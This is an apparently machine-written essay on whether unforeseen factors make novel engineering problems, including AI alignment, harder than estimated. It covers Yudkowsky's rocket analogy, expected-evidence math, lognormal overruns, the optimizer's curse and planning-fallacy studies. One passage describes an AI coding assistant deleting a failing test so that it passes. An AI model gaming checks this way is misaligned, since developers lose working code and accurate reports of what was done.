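# Does uncertainty about a new engineering problem mean it will be harder than expected?

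## The claim that surprises make new engineering problems harder

Engineers, governments and software firms often have to estimate how hard a new project will be before they know everything it involves, and many of these estimates prove too low. By the late 1960s the American defence industry had a slang word, "unk-unks", for factors that nobody had foreseen. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the idea to alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. Nobody has built a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at every kind of mental work, so any statement about how hard it will be to align one is a forecast. Some writers argue that the parts of the task researchers do not yet understand will, on the whole, make it harder than the forecasts suggest.

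### The rocket comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, made this argument on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, in the episode *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). When a host asked whether advanced AI could still turn out well, Yudkowsky answered that a good outcome would mean he had been wrong. He said he was certainly wrong about something, but he did not expect the error to make the problem easier, as a good outcome would require. He compared this to building a rocket for the first time ever. The builder will make a mistake somewhere, but it would be surprising if the mistake sent the rocket "twice as high on half the fuel you thought was required" and left it easier to steer than the builder had feared.

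The other host said that a mistake more usually makes the rocket blow up. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that with AI the rocket then ignites the atmosphere. He was alluding to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists worried early on that a bomb might set off fusion in the nitrogen of the air, but they did the calculations and found this extremely unlikely. Yudkowsky complained that nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI.

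Just before the rocket comparison, Yudkowsky imagined a team that is writing a new operating system and has heard of computer security but doubts that it is really so hard. He put the team's chance of producing a secure system at effectively zero.

Earlier in the interview, Yudkowsky made the same point using the history of AI. People who approach a problem for the first time do not know why it will be hard, so they imagine easy ways to do it. They try those ways, fail, try cleverer ones, fail again, and gradually learn what the obstacles are. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, the 1956 meeting that gave AI its name, hoped that ten researchers could make substantial progress in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. By his count it took about seventy years. Yudkowsky had met two of the organisers, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, and thought they were anything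 but idiots. He argued that even able people find it hard to see obstacles before an experiment runs into them.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject three years later, using real spacecraft as examples. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) takes Mars Observer as its main example of a costly surprise. NASA approved this probe in 1984, launched it in 1992 at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it three days before it should have entered orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted.

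Yudkowsky calls the underlying problem "Murphy's Curse of Novelty", after the saying that whatever can go wrong will. He notes that an optimist could have truthfully said before the launch that NASA had flown earlier probes, could test this one in a vacuum chamber, and knew the relevant physics. He grants that these advantages brought the mission close to success. But the earlier probes differed from Mars Observer, no chamber on Earth could reproduce eleven months of leaking vapour in zero gravity, and knowing the laws of physics did not tell the engineers how this arrangement of tanks and valves would behave. He expects work on superintelligence to follow the usual course of science, in which the first dozen ideas "fail under load", meaning that they pass the tests and then break in real use.

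*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also makes this comparison throughout. Steven Adler, in his review, summarises the book as saying that even the most demanding space mission is easier than controlling a superintelligence would be. People who send probes to places nobody has visited can at least rely on exact engineering to get the probes there.

Much of the 2026 essay defends a separate claim, that humanity gets only one try at superintelligence. That claim concerns how much harm a bad surprise does, while the claim about surprises concerns whether they tend to help or hurt. In 1982 engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander, which had worked on the surface of Mars for six years, to spare its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. On a test bench, someone could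 have fixed the same mistake in an afternoon. A person could accept that alignment allows only one try and still doubt that surprises mostly hurt, or the reverse.

### The inference in three steps

Without the rockets, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The problem is new, so whoever estimates its difficulty leaves out things that will matter.
2. The things left out are mostly obstacles.
3. So the problem is harder than the estimate.

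In the 1950s, several de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in commercial service, crashed because of metal fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated stress. The engineers had not accounted for this because they had no experience of how a pressurised jet would age.

The argument depends largely on the claim that omissions are mostly obstacles, and its defenders give two kinds of reason for that claim. One is that there are few ways to succeed. A reader's comment under the *Transcript* of Yudkowsky's follow-up session with Bankless suggests treating the arrival of human-level AI as an engineering problem. The commenter argues that even if the problem turns out weirder than anyone expected, it is still an engineering problem, and nearly every course of action still fails to produce the wanted result. Similarly, a cake recipe works because of a particular combination of ingredients,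 heat and time, and changing one of them at random will usually make the cake worse.

The other kind of reason, the one in Yudkowsky's history of AI, is about the order in which people discover things. Planners choose a route that looks as if it will work and reject routes with visible obstacles, so any obstacles on the chosen route are ones they failed to see. On this account, the plan is optimistic because of how people arrive at plans, even if pleasant surprises are as common as nasty ones.

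The conclusion follows from the two previous steps only if the person estimating has not already allowed for omissions. A builder who expects a job to take ten weeks might quote thirteen, knowing that something always comes up. The next bad surprise may then do no more than use up the extra three weeks.

### Terms

A known unknown is a factor that the estimator has thought of but cannot yet put a value on. For example, a family renovating its kitchen knows that the price of tiles may change before it buys them. An unknown unknown is a factor that the estimator has not thought of, such as a rotten beam behind the kitchen wall. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a press briefing in February 2002, but Lieutenant General William Bunker had used both terms in 1968 to describe the technical problems of complex weapons.

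Engineers and project managers usually use "unknown unknown" to mean a risk. If only bad surprises count, unknown unknowns make projects harder by definition. The wider definition also includes good surprises, so it leaves the question open. The same family may lift the old linoleum and find a sound oak floor it had not thought of, which saves it the price of a new one.

An overrun is the amount by which the actual cost or time exceeds a stated estimate, usually given as a percentage of that estimate. If the family budgets $20,000 for the kitchen and pays $26,000, the overrun is 30 percent. The overrun depends on the budget as well as on what the kitchen costs. If the family had budgeted $26,000, the same kitchen at the same price would have had no overrun.

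The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own task will go better than similar past tasks did. For example, a student who has finished every essay the night before the deadline may expect to finish the next one three days early. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen write in *Time Predictions* (2018) that people frequently underestimate how long an activity will take, and they explain why the sum of several predicted times is usually too low. The planning fallacy can occur without unknown unknowns, which are gaps in what somebody knows about a task, and they can occur without it. The student may know everything about the next essay and still predict badly, because he makes little use of the evidence from earlier ones.

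Forecasters who study such errors distinguish two ways of predicting. To predict how long a trip to the airport will take, someone using the inside view works from the details of that trip, adding up the time for the walk to the car, the motorway and the search for a parking space. Someone using the outside view looks at how long the last ten trips took. Those ten trips are the reference class, the past cases that the forecaster treats as similar enough to predict a new one. Choosing the class takes judgment. If this trip falls on a Friday evening, perhaps only the Friday evening trips should count, and there may have been just two of them. The choice is much harder for a project unlike any before it, since people can disagree about whether any past case belongs in the class.

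Alignment also has everyday examples. Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to make a failing test pass. If the assistant deletes the test instead of fixing the program, it follows the wording of the request but defeats its purpose. Yudkowsky's argument is about far more capable systems, which people could not stop or correct if they turned out to have the wrong goals.

### What "harder than expected" can mean

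"Expected" can refer to three different figures. In ordinary speech, the expected time for a job is usually the most likely one, which statisticians call the mode. A careful planner may instead give the median, the value with half the probability on each side. Statisticians use "expected value" for the mean, the average of all the possible values weighted by their probabilities. The three can differ a lot when things can go wrong by more than they can go right. For example, light traffic saves a driver a few minutes on the way to the airport, while a closed motorway can add hours, so a trip may take longer than its most likely time and still take less than the mean. Yudkowsky's rocket builder compares the fuel needed with the fuel "you thought was required", and the comparison works with any of the three figures. The choice does matter for evidence about real estimates, because jobs can regularly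 run over their most likely cost even when the estimated mean is accurate.

"Harder" is equally vague. It can mean that a problem costs more, takes longer, or is less likely to be solved at all. These often occur together, but not always. A contractor who falls behind on a bridge can double the crew and open it on time at a much higher price. By contrast, no further spending could recover the Mars Observer probe after it was lost on the way to Mars.

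Yudkowsky mostly uses "harder" to mean more likely to fail. He said on the podcast that humanity could work out how to align AI with fifty years and unlimited retries, but he thinks people will not manage it in the time and number of tries they have. A surprise causes delay and expense when people can retry, but it may cause failure when they can't. Budgets and schedules are by far the easiest things to measure, but inferring a probability of failure from a record of overruns takes an extra step.

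Whether a problem is harder than expected also depends on whose estimate is used. A promoter wants others to approve or pay for a plan, while a critic thinks it will fail. A neutral forecaster, such as an insurer setting a premium, loses money by erring in either direction. Suppose a promoter gives a rocket launch a 90 percent chance of success and a critic gives it 5 percent. If the true chance was 50 percent, the launch was harder than the promoter thought and much easier than the critic thought.

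The podcast passage doesn't make clear whose errors Yudkowsky means. He had just been talking about his own mistakes, but he also mentioned the people who do not think alignment will be very hard, so a listener can take the errors to be his or theirs. The rocket builder in his comparison is a promoter who believes his design will fly, whereas Yudkowsky is a critic on alignment. Some of his opponents object that the comparison fits only the second reading. The general inference is unclear in the same way, because "harder than the estimate" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the estimate.

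Probability theory can show what follows from ignorance alone. Experiments on time estimates, the records of large and first-of-a-kind projects, and cases in which experts were too pessimistic show which way people's actual estimates have erred. Applying any of this to alignment requires further evidence about how closely AI development resembles those projects and how alignment research has gone so far compared with what people predicted.

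## What probability theory says about surprises and difficulty

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities she states match how often the events happen. For example, 70 percent of the projects she gives a 70 percent chance of success do succeed. Such a forecaster may know very little about a new engineering problem, and surprises will often change her estimate of its difficulty, but on average they won't move it up or down. If she could tell beforehand that they would raise it on average, she would have raised it already.

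### Why a calibrated forecaster expects no net change

Statisticians call the rule behind this the law of total expectation. Writers on AI often call it conservation of expected evidence, a name Yudkowsky proposed in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), more than fifteen years before the Bankless interview. The reference entry of the same name on the forum LessWrong lists both names.

To derive it, let H stand for "the problem is hard" and E for "the test shows trouble". A hard problem either shows trouble in the test or does not, so the probabilities of those two cases add up to the probability that the problem is hard:

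P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

Each term on the right equals the chance of that test result multiplied by the chance that the problem is hard given that result. Mathematicians write "given" as an upright bar:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the forecaster's belief before the test. The right side is the average of her two possible beliefs afterwards, weighted by the chance of each result.

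Suppose an engineer thinks a problem is equally likely to be hard or easy. Her test shows trouble 80 percent of the time when a problem is hard and 30 percent of the time when it is easy. Her chance of seeing trouble is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.55. If she sees trouble, her probability that the problem is hard rises to 0.40/0.55, about 0.73. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.10/0.45, about 0.22. Weighted by the chances of each result, 0.55 and 0.45, these two probabilities average to 0.5, the probability she started with.

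Trouble is the more likely result in this example, so most forecasters in her position would get bad news. Good news is rarer but moves her forecast further, by 28 points compared with 23 for bad news, and the average change is zero. Someone who counts how often forecasts get worse but ignores how far they move may see a bias where there is none.

The rule also applies to surprises whose nature nobody can guess. Suppose a builder knows of $100 million worth of work on a job, and in her experience one job in five also has a surprise that adds about $50 million. She therefore estimates $110 million. The job will cost $40 million more than that if a surprise comes and $10 million less if none does. Because surprises come on only one job in five, these errors average out to zero. Every surprise in this example is an obstacle, yet her jobs cost no more on average than she estimates. So the second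 step of the inference, that omissions are mostly obstacles, can be true while the conclusion is false.

Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake that the rule forbids with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published a book against the trials in 1631. The court took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. Fear in prison counted against the accused, and so did calm. An engineer makes the same mistake if she takes a failed test as a sign that the problem is hard and a passed test as a sign that the trouble is well hidden. She can reasonably treat a passed test as weak evidence, but the two results can't both raise the probability that the problem is hard. If the test shows trouble 80 percent of the time whether the problem is hard or easy, both results should leave her estimate at 50 percent.

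The rule applies to pessimists too. Suppose a critic gives a project a 95 percent chance of failure and thinks it 90 percent likely that the next piece of news will raise her estimate to 97. For her expected estimate to stay at 95, the news in the remaining cases must lower it to 77 on average. In the 2007 post, Yudkowsky notes that results that fit a confident theory can strengthen it only slightly, while a failed prediction must weaken it a lot. Someone nearly certain of failure must therefore expect her largest surprises, including any discovery that her own model is wrong, to be pleasant.

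These averages use the forecaster's own probabilities. If she is wrong about how often surprises come, she can apply the law correctly and still raise her estimates year after year. The law therefore can't show that real estimates are unbiased. It does imply that a steady upward drift in someone's estimates is evidence about how she estimates, and that she could have used her own record to correct it.

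### How lopsided outcomes produce overruns

The law of total expectation applies to the mean but not to the median or the mode, and an honest forecaster who reports a median or mode can expect it to rise. Erik Bernhardsson, a software engineer, gives an example in *Why software projects take longer than you think* (2019). A task is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. The median is one week, but the mean is 1.17 weeks, because the slow case adds a whole week and the fast case saves only half a week.

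Bernhardsson models larger tasks with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. This suits jobs that can run over by any amount but can't take negative time. A job is as likely to take more than twice the median as less than half of it. Sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm, sets the distribution's width. At a sigma of 1, about two thirds of jobs take between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median.

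For a project with a median of ten months and a sigma of 1, the mode is the median multiplied by e^(−σ²), or 3.7 months. The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), or 16.5 months. Four contractors who agree completely about the project could therefore quote very different figures:

| Figure quoted | Months | Share of projects that take longer | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3.7 | 84% | 348% |
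| Median | 10 | 50% | 65% |
| Mean | 16.5 | 31% | 0% |
| 95th percentile | 52 | 5% | −68% |

A contractor who quotes the most likely time will be late on 84 percent of jobs and will, on average, take about four and a half times as long as promised. A client who assumes that the quote is an average will think him wildly optimistic, even though his beliefs about the work may be accurate. A contractor who quotes the mean finishes early on 69 percent of jobs, but a few very late ones use up the time saved.

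Unfinished projects add to the impression that everything runs late. Suppose a large number of projects are expected to take 16.5 months on average. Half finish within ten months, taking 5.2 months on average, and the other half take 27.7 months on average. Someone who visits the building sites after ten months will see only the slower half, whose expected finishing dates have moved back, even though the average for all the projects is still 16.5 months.

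Bernhardsson tested his idea on a public dataset of software tasks with estimated and actual times. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1, while the mean was 1.81. He concluded that the developers were good at estimating the median and bad at estimating the mean, but warned that this was a single dataset he found online. When he fitted a curve with fatter tails, the mean ratio was infinite, but the curve also implied that one task in ten thousand would take 55 million times its estimate, which no record of finished work could confirm. Records of large projects are better for measuring such tails.

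Adding up estimates for lopsided tasks also causes trouble, because medians, unlike means, can't simply be summed. Bernhardsson takes three tasks with a median of one week each and sigmas of 0.5, 1 and 2. A manager who adds the medians gets three weeks. The total actually has a median of four weeks and a mean of 10.2, and the most uncertain task contributes more than seven weeks of that mean.

So far the width of the distribution has stayed the same. People who say that uncertainty makes a problem harder usually imagine that the distribution gets wider while its centre stays put. What happens then depends on which figure they take as the centre:

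| Sigma | Mean, if the median stays at 10 months | Median, if the mean stays at 16.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 16.5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 30.8 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 73.9 | 2.2 |

If the median is fixed, more uncertainty raises the average duration quite steeply. It makes the typical project shorter if the mean is fixed instead, because a few disastrously long projects keep the average up. Which column applies depends on where the estimate came from, and probability theory can't settle that. An engineer who asks herself how long a job like this normally takes has probably fixed the median, while a ministry that divides its total bridge spending by the number of bridges has fixed the mean.

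With the median fixed at ten months, a wider distribution makes both very long and very short completion times more likely. When sigma rises from 1 to 2, the chance of taking more than fifty months goes from 5 to 21 percent, and so does the chance of finishing within two months. The mean rises because fifty months is forty months above the median, while two months is only eight below it.

### Steps, parts and alternative routes

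Most problems consist of smaller ones, and how these fit together affects the difficulty of the whole. Suppose a rocket needs ten steps to work in sequence, such as ignition, separation and engine restart, and each works 90 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten work is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. An engineer who looks at each step separately may not notice that the rocket will fail about two times in three.

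A calibrated forecaster does this multiplication, so the result doesn't surprise her, but she would be surprised if the list of steps were incomplete. Two more steps that nobody had thought of, each with a 90 percent chance of success, would lower the overall chance to 28 percent. If past projects of this kind usually had about two missing steps, she can allow for them without knowing what they are.

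Independence is a strong assumption. If one cause decided whether every step worked, such as a single batch of metal used for every part, the chance of success would stay at 90 percent. Real projects usually fall between these two cases. Suppose half of all teams are careful and get each step right 98 percent of the time, while the rest manage 82 percent. Across all teams, each step still works 90 percent of the time on average, and the whole sequence works 48 percent of the time. When steps tend to succeed or fail together, which is called positive correlation, a chain of necessary steps is more likely to succeed than multiplying their separate probabilities would imply.

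Work done in parallel has the same problem with deadlines. If a factory needs five parts before it can open, and each has a 50 percent chance of arriving on time, all five will be on time only 3 percent of the time. If every part has a median of ten months and a sigma of 1, the median time until the last one arrives is 31 months. Both figures again assume that the delays are independent. If the same port strike held up every part equally, the factory's median would be ten months and its chance of opening on time would be 50 percent.

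Alternative routes, by contrast, make success more likely. Suppose five teams independently try different ways of making a vaccine, each with a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83 percent. Someone who studies the teams one by one and finds that each will probably fail could easily conclude, wrongly, that there will be no vaccine. If there are two more independent routes with the same odds that nobody has thought of yet, the chance of success rises to 92 percent. Unknown unknowns of this type make the problem easier than estimated.

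Correlation between the teams' results lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. If all five teams target the same viral protein and it turns out to be the wrong one, they all fail. In the extreme case, five teams have no better chance than one. In a less extreme case, the disease is equally likely to be easy or difficult to vaccinate against, and each team succeeds 55 percent of the time if it is easy and 5 percent if it is difficult. Each team still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 60 percent, compared with 83 percent if their results were independent.

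Engineers can also combine the two arrangements. If each of the rocket's ten steps has an independent backup that works 90 percent of the time, each step works 99 percent of the time and the whole sequence works 90 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent without backups. A backup doesn't help if it fails from the same cause as the main system.

The same increase in uncertainty can make one project much harder and another much easier, depending on whether the project needs all of its tasks to finish or only one. Suppose five independent tasks each have a median of ten months and a sigma of 1. A project that needs all five has a median of 31 months, while a project that needs only whichever finishes first has a median of 3.2 months. Raising sigma to 2, which makes each task much more uncertain, increases the first project's median to 96 months and reduces the second's to about one month.

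The argument that alignment has few ways to succeed is therefore a claim about the problem's structure, namely that it has many necessary steps and few independent routes to a solution. That may be true, but ignorance about the problem doesn't establish it. Someone has to show what the steps are, or that similar problems had many of them.

### Choosing the plan that looks cheapest

Planners usually compare several designs and take the one with the best estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen design then tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when none of the estimates is biased.

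A hypothetical planner has five designs for a tunnel, each of which would actually cost $100 million. Engineers estimate the cost of each design separately, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 20 percent. The planner picks the design with the lowest estimate. By Smith and Winkler's figures, the best-looking of five such options looks better than it is by an average of 1.16 standard deviations, so the lowest estimate is about 23 percent too low on average. The planner expects to pay $77 million but pays $100 million, which is 30 percent over the estimate. The lowest estimate would be 11 percent too low with two designs and 31 percent too low with ten.

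Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these results and adds a short proof that, in terms of costs, the design a planner chooses will on average cost at least as much as estimated. The proof compares the chosen design with the one that is truly cheapest. The chosen design's estimate is no higher, because the planner picked the lowest estimate, and its true cost is no lower. Its true cost minus its estimate is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the cheapest design. That difference averages zero for the cheapest design, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

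The effect shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, because the planner then picks the best one more often. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22 in the original paper. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, up from 0.05.

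The effect is also weaker when estimates share errors. Suppose two designs cost the same, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate will be too low 75 percent of the time, and the planner will choose a design whose estimate is too low. If both estimates always have the same error, the chosen one is too low only half the time and is right on average. Smith and Winkler mention plans for developing an oil field, which may all depend on one guess about how much oil is there. A bad guess makes all the plans look better or all look worse, without giving the planner a reason to prefer one.

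How correlation changes these results depends on what the planner needs:

| Situation | Independent | Everything goes right or wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| Ten necessary steps, each 90% likely to work | 35% chance of success | 90% |
| Five necessary parts, each 50% likely to be on time | 3% chance that all are on time | 50% |
| Five alternative routes, each 30% likely to work | 83% chance that one works | 30% |
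| Lowest of five estimates with 20% error | 23% too low | Right on average |

The optimizer's curse supports the point in Yudkowsky's history of AI that planners end up on routes whose obstacles they have missed. Novelty makes the curse worse, because estimates of unfamiliar work have larger errors. If the error on each tunnel design were 40 percent instead of 20, the lowest of five estimates would be 46 percent too low. So more uncertainty does mean a larger unpleasant surprise for a planner who takes the lowest estimate at face value. Comparing designs is still useful when their true costs differ, because the one with the lowest estimate will usually cost less than one picked at random.

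*What causes post-decision disappointment* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) tries to measure how much of a real overrun comes from this kind of selection. It studies 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, with about six bids per contract on average. The lowest bidder won 86 percent of them. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion, an overrun of 11 percent. The paper estimates that systematic bias explains about 24 percent of that overrun and selection explains the rest.

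The split depends on their statistical model, since nobody can see what the losing bidders would have charged in the end. Highway contracts are also routine work, and the overrun includes only cost increases after the bids came in. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated data in which systematic bias caused 44 percent of the disappointment. When they analysed only the chosen options with standard methods, all of it appeared to come from systematic bias. A researcher who studies only projects that somebody chose to build may therefore blame optimism for an overrun that selection produced.

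A planner can avoid the optimizer's curse by moving each estimate towards the average for similar projects. Suppose the true costs of similar tunnels vary around $100 million with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the estimates have errors of the same size. An estimate of $77 million should then move halfway to the average, to $88.5 million. Smith and Winkler proved that a planner who corrects every estimate this way and then chooses the best option is not disappointed on average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes an article from a year after Smith and Winkler's that took much the same approach.

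Ben-Haim objects that the planner needs a source for the distribution of true costs. A road builder can take it from hundreds of earlier contracts, but someone planning the first machine of its kind has to guess, and a bad guess can leave the estimate too low or make it too high.

### Should surprises spread a forecast both ways?

AI forecasters have argued about how much to allow for the unexpected. Many mention Hofstadter's law, a joke by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Taken literally, the law makes calibrated estimates impossible, because any estimate raised to allow for it would still be too low.

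Hofstadter's law comes up in *AI Timelines* (2023), a written debate between the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about when AI would be able to do nearly all the jobs that people can do remotely. Kokotajlo allowed for the law by adding a few years to his forecast. One of his opponents objected that a forecast should be stretched in proportion to its length unless there is a specific reason to do otherwise. Kokotajlo answered that the law was basically the planning fallacy. He argued that it applies when someone forecasts by imagining a series of steps, but not when someone extends a trend. For example, people don't take decades of steady improvement in computer chips and halve the slope to be safe. Kokotajlo could easily imagine the milestone in 2025, two years away, so he doubled the wait and gave 2027 as his median, but he would not have added fifteen years for the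 same reason.

In the comments, a reader named davidconrad wrote that he and others had been adding "fudge factors" to their forecasts to allow for unknown unknowns. Another commenter replied that unknown unknowns differ from Hofstadter's law. They may include accelerants as well as blockers, so the commenter argued that a forecaster who takes them seriously should give more probability to both early and late dates. This commenter thought many people add probability only to late dates, and considered that a huge mistake.

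davidconrad replied that his own experience came from civil engineering and from bringing consumer products to market, where the unknowns were mostly blockers. He agreed that computer chips and solar panels looked different. Surprises there seemed to fall fairly evenly on both sides, or even to favour faster progress. He asked what makes a field go one way or the other. The other commenter said that his experience was simply the planning fallacy, which is a fact about how people forecast and not about the world.

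The planning fallacy may well be part of the reason builders keep being late, but the structure of the work matters too. Nearly every part of a bridge design has to work, and the designer has already removed the difficulties she could see, so an unforeseen change is more likely to spoil the design than to improve it. The price of solar panels, by contrast, depends on thousands of separate efforts, and manufacturers can adopt the ones that succeed and drop the rest. The price trend also reflects past surprises of both kinds, so extending it already allows for an average amount of bad luck. Bridges don't have to cost more than expected, though, because a builder who knows that most of her surprises will be blockers can include them in the estimate, as the builder with the $110 million job did.

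Cotra raised a different objection in the debate itself. She argued that when the question is whether something will take more or less than four years, almost any uncertainty pushes towards "more", because "there's little room for it to push in the other direction". Something can arrive at most four years early, but it can be arbitrarily late. Another participant asked why the same would not hold for twenty years. Cotra answered that it might, but that there are many more examples of big society-wide changes in twenty years than in four.

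Widening a lognormal forecast can make a wait of more than four years more or less likely, depending on the median. With a median of three years, raising sigma from 0.5 to 1 makes the longer wait more likely, as Cotra says, and its chance goes from 28 to 39 percent. With a median of ten years, the same change raises the chance of waiting less than four years from 3 to 18 percent. If the median is exactly four years, about where Kokotajlo had put it, the chance stays at 50 percent. Cotra's argument is stronger as a point about necessary steps. She worried that AI systems might still lack several particular abilities, such as learning new skills from a few examples and coping with strange inputs. If the milestone required all of them, doubt about each would lower the chance of reaching it in four years.

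### Preparing for the worst without expecting it

People often have good reason to prepare for a longer or harder project than they expect. Suppose a firm has to rent a construction yard in advance for the project with a median of ten months and a sigma of 1. Each month it rents but doesn't need wastes $1 million. Each month the lease falls short costs $9 million, because the firm has to move its equipment and pay idle workers.

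The firm can decide how long to rent the yard by considering one more month at a time. If F is the probability that the project will be over by then, the extra month wastes $1 million with probability F and saves $9 million with probability 1 − F. The month is worth renting while 9 × (1 − F) is greater than F, which holds until F reaches 0.9. The firm should therefore rent the yard for 36 months, the 90th percentile, even though it believes the project is as likely as not to finish within ten.

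If a missing month and a wasted month cost the same, the firm should rent for ten months, the median. If a missing month costs 99 times as much as a wasted one, it should rent for about 102 months, the 99th percentile. If a wasted month costs nine times as much as a missing one, the best lease is only 2.8 months, but this does not imply optimism about the project.

More uncertainty can change how much time to plan for even if the median doesn't move. If the completion time is lognormal with a median of ten months, raising sigma from 1 to 2 raises the 90th percentile from 36 months to 130. Someone who says "we know so little about this that we should allow ten years" may be giving excellent advice about how long a lease to sign, but that isn't a prediction that the work will take ten years.

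Yudkowsky's claim that humanity gets only one try at superintelligence works like the cost of a missing month. If a failure can't be undone, it is worth preparing for difficulties that probably won't occur. Even someone who thinks alignment is likely to be easy could accept this.

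## Experiments on how people estimate the time a task will take

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. They thought people commit it because they take the inside view and treat the task at hand as a special case. They therefore expected people to underestimate the time a task will take by more when the task seems more unusual. If so, novelty makes estimates too low for a psychological reason, whether or not the new task has hidden obstacles.

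### Students and their deadlines

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested these ideas in five studies of university students. They first telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student predicted when they would hand in their thesis, then gave one date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could and another assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when the theses arrived.

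| Prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 49% |

The averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so they understate the delay.

The students could miss their best guess 70 percent of the time without being biased if they gave the most likely date. If completion times follow a lognormal distribution with a sigma of about 0.5, someone who correctly predicts the most likely time will still finish later in 70 percent of cases, and will take about 1.5 times as long as predicted on average. The students who finished took 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. Their worst-case dates are harder to explain without bias, because people who allow for everything going as badly as possible should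 nearly always finish by the date they give, and about half of the students did not.

In the next study, 101 students each named a school task and another task that they meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay and fixing a bicycle. On average they gave themselves a 74 percent chance of finishing the school task by the date they predicted, and a 70 percent chance for the other task. They finished 37 percent of the school tasks and 43 percent of the others by those dates. Their confidence shows that they were not just giving the most likely date while knowing that they would probably miss it. Buehler and colleagues had told some students that the predictions would be checked against the results, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest.

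Another 78 students spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder while they predicted when they would finish a school project. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were about how the work would go, 7 percent were about past projects, and 3 percent were about problems that might come up. The students tended to blame temporary circumstances when they explained why an earlier project of their own had been late, but less so when they explained a friend's lateness.

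Buehler and colleagues then tried to make students use their past experience. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. Some students only predicted when they would be done. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments, but they still took a day longer than they predicted. A third group recalled the same facts and also described how they might end up finishing the tutorial at their usual time. These students predicted seven days on average and took seven.

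The exercise didn't make their individual predictions more accurate, though. The predictions missed by about two days on average, like everyone else's, but now as many were too pessimistic as too optimistic.

The students also said that they usually finished such assignments about one day before the deadline. They finished the tutorial three to five days before its deadline, so a student who had based her prediction on her own record would have been much too pessimistic. The outside view works only if the record is accurate and the new task resembles the old ones. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) point out in *Backward planning* that forecasters can seldom find comparable projects easily.

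The tutorial took only about an hour of work, so a student who finished it two days late had probably started late or been held up by other things, rather than found it harder than she expected. Wiese and colleagues distinguish the time people spend working on a task from the date they finish it, and note that people are more prone to underestimate the date. An unforeseen technical obstacle would mainly add to the working time, so much of the evidence for the planning fallacy is about delays with other causes.

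### Predictions by outsiders

Buehler and colleagues recruited 123 observers to see whether outsiders would do better. Each observer saw the deadline and predicted date of one student who had simply made a prediction about the tutorial. Some also saw the thoughts the student had written down while predicting, others saw the student's account of past assignments, and the rest saw both.

| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error | Finished by predicted date |
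|---|---|---|---|---|
| The students themselves | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Observers who saw the student's thoughts | 8.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 66% |
| Observers who saw the student's past record | 8.8 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68% |
| Observers who saw both | 8.7 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 71% |

The students were 1.3 days too optimistic on average, and the observers were 1.7 days too pessimistic. The observers considered possible problems about four times as often as the students did. Even observers who knew nothing about a student's record added two and a half days to the student's prediction, which was more than the students' optimism called for.

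Buehler and colleagues do not expect outsiders to always be too pessimistic. The observers relied partly on the students' past lateness, and the students happened to finish this task earlier than usual. If the students had finished later than usual, the observers might have been too optimistic.

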